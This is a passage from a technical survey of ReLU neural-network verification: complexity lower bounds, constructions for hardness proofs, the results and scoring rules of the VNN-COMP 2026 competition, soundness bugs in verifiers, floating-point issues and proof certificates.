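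The output is the sum of all the spikes. For example, one graph has red vertices 1 and 2, green vertices 4 and 8, a blue vertex 13, and edges 1–8, 1–13, 8–13, 2–4 and 4–13. The network for this graph uses 30 ReLUs.

| Input (red, green, blue) | From vertices | From edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8, 13) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 4, 13) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (1.5, 8, 13) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first row is a clique. In the second, the edge 2–13 is missing, and in the third, 1.5 does not select a red vertex. Each colour and each pair of colours can contribute at most 1, so the total can exceed 5 only if all six contribute. Every input must then be close to a vertex's number, and every pair of selected vertices must have an edge. Subtracting 5 from the total gives a network whose output is positive somewhere exactly when the graph has a clique.

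Earlier reductions put no limit on the number of inputs, so they did not apply to networks with few inputs. In this reduction, the network has only as many inputs as the clique has vertices. A method that solved positivity in time N^o(d) would therefore find cliques faster than is possible under the ETH.

### The lower bounds

Froese and colleagues prove three lower bounds for positivity. All of them assume the ETH, and ρ can again be any computable function.

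- If the number of hidden layers L is fixed, no algorithm runs in time ρ(d) · N^o(d). This holds for every L, including L = 1.
- If the input dimension is fixed, even at d = 1, no algorithm runs in time ρ(L) · N^o(L).
- If both can grow, no algorithm runs in time ρ(L, d) · N^o((L + d)²).

They also show that positivity is W[L]-hard in the input dimension for each fixed L. With more hidden layers, the network can evaluate formulas with more alternating levels of "and" and "or", which correspond to higher levels of the W-hierarchy. With one input and no limit on depth, positivity is NP-hard.

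The proof for one input shows how depth can replace inputs. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and we ask whether it can be true with exactly three of them set to true. A network with three inputs can take the numbers of those three variables separately, while a network with one input can take them combined as 472 and extract the digits 4, 7 and 2, one per hidden layer. The first layer counts how many of the numbers 100, 200, …, 900 are no larger than the input and gets 4. The next layer works on the remaining 72 in the same way. More generally, d inputs and L layers of this kind can supply about L·d numbers, which is why depth and input dimension multiply.

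The third bound rules out a running time such as N^(L + d), which the first two would allow. The bounds do not rule out an algorithm that runs in time n^(c·d) for some c below 1, and Froese and colleagues leave open whether one exists. For one hidden layer of 300 neurons and five inputs, n^d is about 2.4 trillion, while n^(c·d) with c = 1/2 is about 1.6 million.

### From all inputs to a box

Positivity covers all possible inputs, whereas a robustness query covers only a box, but this restriction does not make the problem easier. In the clique network, every input that matters lies between 0 and V³, so searching that box gives the same answer as searching the whole space. Froese and colleagues conclude that approximating a network's maximum over a box or another polyhedron to within any factor is just as hard, because any such approximation would reveal whether the maximum is positive.

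The lower bounds also apply when the box is small. They hold even for networks without biases, if one input is added. Halving every input of such a network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Searching any box centred at the origin, however small, is therefore enough to determine whether the output is positive anywhere in the whole space.

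### Four neurons per layer

The lower bound for networks with one input uses wide layers. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (October 2026) instead fix the width and let only the depth grow. They ask whether a network with one input x outputs zero for some x between 0 and 1.

A network of width 1 can be verified in polynomial time. Each layer computes a monotone function of a single number, so the whole network is monotone too. With L hidden layers, it has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, and a verifier can check each one.

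The problem is NP-complete at width 4. Its complexity at widths 2 and 3 was still open in October 2026, although Bournez and colleagues conjecture that it is already NP-hard at width 2. A network of width 2 can have exponentially many pieces, as the tent map shows, but that alone does not make verification hard.

**Storing an assignment in one number.** The proof again starts from 3-SAT. The single input has to encode the truth values of all the variables, and the network has to read them one at a time. Ordinary binary digits don't work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network cannot jump. The construction therefore writes x in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. If the first digit is 1, x lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 3, x is at least 3/4. The gap between these ranges gives a continuous function room to rise from 1 to 3:

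- up to x = 1/2, the function is 1;
- between 1/2 and 3/4, it is 8x − 3;
- from 3/4 on, it is 3.

Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the first digit moves the next digit to the front. The network adds the old first digit back at the end, so x returns to its original value after a full round and can be used for the next clause.

A second number, p, records which clauses have failed. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p with 3/4 + p/4. The first time it reads a digit that satisfies the clause, it subtracts 3/4 from p. After the last clause, p is zero exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause.

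Bournez and colleagues illustrate this with the formula (A or not B) and (not A or B). If A is true and B is false, the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

| Step | x | p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7/16 | 0 |
| Open the first clause | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read A: true, clause satisfied | 13/16 | 0 |
| Read B: false | 7/16 | 0 |
| Open the second clause | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read A: true, no match | 13/16 | 3/4 |
| Read B: false, no match | 7/16 | 3/4 |

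The result is 3/4 because the second clause fails. If both variables are true, the input is 5/16 and the result is 0. This part needs only three neurons per layer, so width 3 is enough for NP-completeness if x must be a valid encoding.

**The fractal gadget.** A verifier has to consider every x between 0 and 1, including those that do not encode an assignment. The network therefore also needs a test for valid encodings. In its ideal form, the test applies the following function F once per variable:

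| First base-4 digit of x | F(x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4x − 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4x − 3 |

F removes the first digit if it is valid and sends every other input to 1, where it stays. For two variables, 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0, while 0.4 goes to 0.6 and then to 1. After v rounds, the result is 0 only for the 2^v valid encodings. Each additional round splits every zero into two, which gives the set of zeros its fractal structure. Because the network repeats the same small function, it can recognise exponentially many points with only two neurons per layer.

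F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network replaces each jump with a steep line over an interval of length ε. This creates false zeros. With two variables, one false zero lies at 1/4 − ε/4, just below the one-digit number 1/4. A filter then fills in the missing digit with a 1, which gives 5/16, a valid encoding that the clause test can evaluate.

The fourth neuron carries the result of F past the clause test, and the network adds that result to the number of failed clauses. The output is 0 for some x if the formula has a satisfying assignment, and at least 1/2 for every x otherwise. At the centre of the box, x = 1/2, the output is at least 1. If we treat the output as a margin, checking whether it reaches 0 in the box is therefore a local robustness query with radius 1/2.

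### Repeating the same block

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) applies one network of width 4 repeatedly, feeding its four outputs back in as inputs, as happens, for example, when a neural controller acts at every time step. The verifier has to determine whether some starting point in one box can reach another box within T steps.

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
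|---|---|
| T, written in unary (a million steps take a million marks) | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary (a million steps take 20 digits) | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in time exponential in the input size. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem, whether or not P = NP. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that answers every instance correctly.

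The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by applying the network a fixed number of times per machine step. Two of the four numbers store the machine's tape and state in base-4 digits, and the third is working space. The fourth becomes positive if the simulation reads an invalid digit, and it never decreases after that. If a verifier could handle an unlimited number of steps, it could determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible.

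An ordinary robustness query runs a network once, so the last two rows do not apply to it. Unrolling T applications gives an ordinary network T times as deep, which falls under the NP-complete case.

### Does width matter?

*Iterated Narrow Networks* concludes that, in practice, the computation needed for verification grows with depth, or the number of steps, and not with width. This seems to contradict the formula n^(L·d), whose value increases by a factor of a billion when the width of an ACAS Xu network doubles, but the effect of width depends on what else is held fixed.

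| Fixed | Free to grow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| depth and input dimension | width | polynomial, with degree about L·d |
| depth and width | input dimension | polynomial, because the number of ReLUs is bounded |
| depth | width and input dimension | NP-hard, even with one hidden layer |
| width (4) and input dimension (1) | depth | NP-complete |

The conclusion is right in that limiting the width to four neurons does not make verification easy, and width alone can only make the running time grow polynomially. But a running time that grows as a polynomial of degree 30 is impractical. The first lower bound also shows that the exponent must grow with the input dimension at any fixed depth. For networks with many inputs, extra width can therefore greatly increase the running time, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case if the ETH is true.

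### Constructed and trained networks

These results show that hard networks exist, but not that training produces them. The width-4 networks in particular look nothing like trained ones. To keep errors from growing as they pass through the clause test, ε has to be as small as

4^−(m² + m + 2mv + 2v + 2)

for m clauses and v variables. With 40 clauses and ten variables, that is about 10^−1,482. The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 10^−324, so an ordinary computer program could not even store ε directly.

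The clique networks are less artificial, with one hidden layer, at most two inputs per neuron, and weights and biases of moderate size. Froese and colleagues conclude that sparse, small weights do not guarantee fast verification, even though Xiao and colleagues found that sparse weights helped on MNIST. A guarantee would need assumptions that keep the regions few and easy to list. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which assumptions would be natural, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

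They suggest special architectures as one solution, such as input-convex networks, in which no weight after the first layer is negative. Such a network computes a convex function. If the margin has this form, a single linear program finds its exact minimum, because raising a neuron's output above its true value cannot lower the margin. The restriction is severe because, with two labels, the margin for one is the negative of the margin for the other, and both can be convex only if the classifier is linear.

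For ordinary networks, typical region counts are a better guide than the worst case. The worst-case formula n^(L·d) allows about 10^51 regions for an ACAS Xu network, while the average-case estimate for random weights is about 20 billion.

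## 2020 to 2026: what verifiers solve, and when their answers are wrong

Worst-case bounds and region counts do not predict how many queries a verifier can decide in practice. Papers that introduce a new verifier only partly show how many it can decide. König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that these papers usually test the new verifier on a few networks, and that the reason for comparing it with particular verifiers is often unclear. In 2020, researchers started a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, to compare verifiers on common problems.

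### How the competition works

Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related problems, each with a time limit. Participants vote on the proposals, and those that get at least half the votes form the regular track. In 2026 this track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and an extended track had six more benchmarks.

The organisers run all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses one of three types of machine, one with 64 virtual processor cores and two with a GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the same type of GPU machine. Teams also choose their tools' settings, and in 2025 they had to do so before the organisers published the final test sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

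The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark, including the 150-point penalties for wrong answers, and rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. This gives a benchmark with 12 problems the same weight as one with 1,080. Since 2025, tools have earned no extra points for speed.

### The 2026 results

The table shows seven of the 13 tools, in order of their final score in the regular track.

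| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bound propagation with case splits on a GPU, solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came close behind. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines many of the established techniques, including star sets, mixed-integer programming, adjustable slopes and branch-and-bound on a GPU, and it solved more than twice as many problems as nnenum, an older tool from the same university.

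SuperSimple is a minimal baseline that runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a case. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so case splits matter mostly for proofs.

α,β-CROWN's overall share of problems solved, 94%, depends on which problems were chosen. Almost a third come from safeNLP, whose text classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these problems. Without safeNLP, its share is 91%. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, by contrast, the proposers removed the easy images, those that plain CROWN can prove robust. Of the 209 problems α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 190 belong to five image-classification benchmarks.

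Results also depend on the settings. König ran eight exact verifiers with their default settings on 79 networks from the literature, with r = 0.012 and up to an hour per query. On 2,500 queries about MNIST networks with ReLUs, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 and BaDNB, another GPU-based verifier, solved 1,188. On 2,500 queries about CIFAR-10 networks, BaDNB solved 2,332 and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks were fragile, and 96% of the queries that at least one GPU-based verifier solved had a counterexample.

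### Why parameter counts mislead

The next table gives the number of problems solved on six of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| 3-SAT networks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Controller stability (lsnc) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
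| Certifiably trained networks | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark contains the ten properties from the Reluplex paper, and Reluplex needed days for some of them. Three tools now solve all 186 problems in the benchmark with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The 3-SAT benchmark turns random logical formulas into networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Half of them have a satisfying assignment, and the benchmark's author knows which. Four tools solved all 100 problems. Random formulas of this size are easy for SAT solvers, and NP-hardness concerns the worst case as formulas grow, so the two results are consistent. nnenum solved only 31 problems, so the encoding is still hard for some methods.

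PyRAT completed 15 proofs on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and by far the largest network in the table, but none on the lsnc network, which has 275 parameters and six inputs. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck completed any proofs on lsnc.

The work of verifying a network depends much more on how many neurons are unstable and how far the bounds are from a proof than on the parameter count, which measures the work of running the network once. Both factors depend on the query. Some VGG-16 queries allow a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. If only a few pixels can change, and only slightly, most neurons are likely to be stable. The lsnc queries instead cover ring-shaped regions of a controller's state space.

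### Measuring the effect of width

The benchmark of certifiably trained networks comes from a larger experiment by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each combination of dataset and radius had a standard network, called CNN-7, and a wider version. Ladner and colleagues report the results.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timeouts |
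|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. Widening the networks more than doubled the timeouts on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, raised them by 70% on TinyImageNet, and made no difference on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

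Because of the timeouts, the results also don't show which CIFAR-10 network is more robust at 2/255. The verifier proved fewer images robust for the wide network than for the standard one, but that may only reflect the time limit. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.61% of the images and the standard one on 72.62%.

There were fewer timeouts at the larger radius, partly because the networks tested at that radius misclassify over 40% of the unaltered images, which need no search. But even among correctly classified images, the standard network timed out on 2.3% at 8/255 and 7.9% at 2/255. Certified training for a larger radius probably leaves fewer unstable neurons.

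Each row covers only one network, trained separately, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The 60 competition problems also overstate how hard these networks are to verify, because Kaulen deliberately chose 18 queries that had timed out and another 18 that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds.

### The evidence on depth

Comparable measurements for depth are scarce. Many papers use three CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep. According to *Fast and Complete*, Base has two convolutional layers and 3,172 ReLUs, Wide has two convolutional layers and 6,244 ReLUs, and Deep has four convolutional layers and 3,756 ReLUs. Deep is usually the easiest to verify, and β-CROWN verified it many times faster than the other two. With a splitting rule from *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), the median number of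 branches was 0 on Deep and 4 on Wide. But each network has its own set of properties to verify, so these results don't isolate the effect of depth.

In the MNIST experiments of Fromherz and colleagues, the method timed out more often on a network with six layers of 20 neurons than on one with three, and more often still on one with nine. However, it timed out far more often on a network with three layers of 40 neurons than on the deeper, narrower one with six layers of 20, although both have 120 neurons. Each size was tested on only one network, and the method was a form of region enumeration rather than branch-and-bound.

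Depth need not add any difficulty. In one construction by Troxell and colleagues, the first layers compute

c + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

for each input coordinate x, where a and b enclose the range over which x can vary. Both ReLUs are then inactive throughout the box, so the result is always c. Interval arithmetic detects this, and every later neuron has a single known value, however many layers follow.

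### Proofs about real numbers

A mathematically exact method can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs or its arithmetic rounds in the wrong direction. Even a correct proof may be about a slightly different function than the deployed network computes, because the proof assumes exact real-number arithmetic and computers round.

Suppose a network's last layer adds 1, 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and −0.5 to get the margin. The exact sum is 0.5. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven decimal digits, so 1 + 100,000,000 becomes 100,000,000, and a computer that adds from left to right gets −0.5. A computer that adds the two large numbers first gets 0.5. The two computers assign different labels because their margins have opposite signs, and a proof over the real numbers is right only about the second.

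With moderate weights, rounding errors are tiny and matter only when the margin is close to zero, but an attacker can look for such cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) show how to search efficiently for images that prove a complete verifier's answer wrong. They conclude that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the danger of malicious networks by building ones that use rounding errors to mislead the verifier.

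*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the full-precision network is the wrong thing to verify. The deployed network's output depends on the number format, the rounding mode and the order of operations, so a bound on the full-precision network may not hold for the deployed one.

One remedy is to include rounding errors in the bounds, which PyRAT's developers say it does on ordinary processors. Another is to use general software verifiers to check the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested this approach and found that it scales poorly. The share of problems solved fell below 10% for whole networks, and networks with 64 to 512 neurons were at the tools' limit. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

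### Hidden counterexamples

Bugs in verifiers are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most hard problems. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof is accepted. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers built on the attention mechanism). The organisers later found these results unsound.

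Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test for such errors, *SoundnessBench*, by training networks to have counterexamples that attacks cannot find. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near a corner of the box and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin, while also training the network to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. They then attacked each network from 1,000 random starts, with 5,000 steps per start, and discarded any planted counterexample if an attack succeeded in its box. The final set has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

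Any proof of robustness for one of these 206 problems is false. The tests, with a limit of 100 seconds, exposed errors in three tools:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned false proofs on networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. In one network, both tools "proved" all nine of these problems when splitting neurons.
- The 2023 version of Marabou returned false proofs on 19 of 20 problems with vision transformers and on all ten problems for a network that uses tanh instead of ReLU.

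No tool returned a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks or on the ReLU networks with ordinary convolutional layers. The errors came from how the tools handled less common layers, not from case splitting on ReLUs.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because they use the same library to compute bounds. For average pooling, it assumed that the averaging window always moves by its own width. Its developers have since corrected this. The example shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to the Gurobi solver, but did not find the exact cause.

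Troxell and colleagues tested for the opposite error, a false counterexample, using problems that are robust by construction. They found several numerical tolerance issues and one bug in popular verifiers.

### Wrong answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the 2026 regular track. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every wrong answer is a false proof.

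| Tool | Wrong answers | Where | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | none |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere | none |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT networks | none |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu | none |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators | sampling cannot prove robustness |
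| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT networks | none |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | none |

SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling and optimisation. If all the outputs it finds satisfy the property, it reports the property as proved, although its developer calls these answers unsound.

NeuralSAT solved 89% of the safeNLP problems but scored zero there because of the penalties for wrong answers. If it had given no answer on the 94 problems it got wrong, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

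Some false proofs may have gone undetected. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool completed more than 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which an attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

### A stricter test for counterexamples

When tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the problem's constraints, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the three-neuron network is robust at r = 1.49995, where its smallest margin is 0.00005. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, the point (1.50005, 0) would count as part of the box, and the margin at that point is −0.00005.

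In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the box. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and sorted the results:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof.

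The second rule covers cases where a tool and the organisers' program round differently. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the organisers' program also rounds and another program could classify a borderline case differently.

### Proof certificates

A verifier can record why it ruled out each case, which makes its proofs checkable, as counterexamples already are. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added these records, called proof certificates, to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

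The certificate is a tree with the same structure as the search. Each inner node records a case split, and each leaf lists multipliers showing that its linear inequalities contradict each other. For the three-neuron network at r = 1, the tree splits on the second and third neurons and has four leaves. The second column follows from the condition that a counterexample must have a margin of at most zero.

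| Second and third neuron | A counterexample needs | The box requires | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| active, active | −x1 ≤ −1.5 | x1 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| active, inactive | −x2 ≤ −1.5 | x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| inactive, active | x2 ≤ −1.5 | −x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| inactive, inactive | x1 ≤ −1.5 | −x1 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

Here both multipliers are 1. In general, the checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that no multiplier is negative, all variables cancel, and the right side is negative. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution. Gokavarapu does these tests with exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier cannot make a false certificate pass. He also proves that a leaf with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers.

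The checker must also confirm that the root of the tree matches the original problem, that each split covers both states of a neuron, and that every tightened limit follows from a permitted rule. Marabou records how it derived each limit by storing two vectors per variable, as *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes.

Tighter relaxations shorten the certificate. At r = 0.7, the triangle relaxation gives P ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.7 and Q ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.7. A counterexample needs x1 + 1.5 ≤ P + Q. Adding the three inequalities gives the contradiction 1.5 ≤ 1.4, so the certificate needs only one leaf.

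### What certificates cost

Checking a leaf takes little more than one vector-matrix multiplication, whereas finding the multipliers requires solving a linear program. The main difficulty is the number of leaves. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for the first ACAS Xu property, and a certificate for that search would have about as many leaves. Elboher, Isac and colleagues note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks, since the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making such proofs smaller.

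No format can keep all certificates short unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

A checker can also reject a certificate for a true property if rounding in the verifier made the multipliers wrong but not the verdict. The checker may have bugs too, but it is much simpler than a verifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recommend writing the checker in a functional programming language, which makes it possible to prove it correct.

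The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal. GPU-based tools could in principle supply them too, because any valid choice of β-CROWN's slopes and multipliers gives a valid bound that a checker could recompute exactly. Such a certificate would rule out errors in the verifier, but it would still apply to the network computed with real numbers, not the rounded version that runs on a computer.
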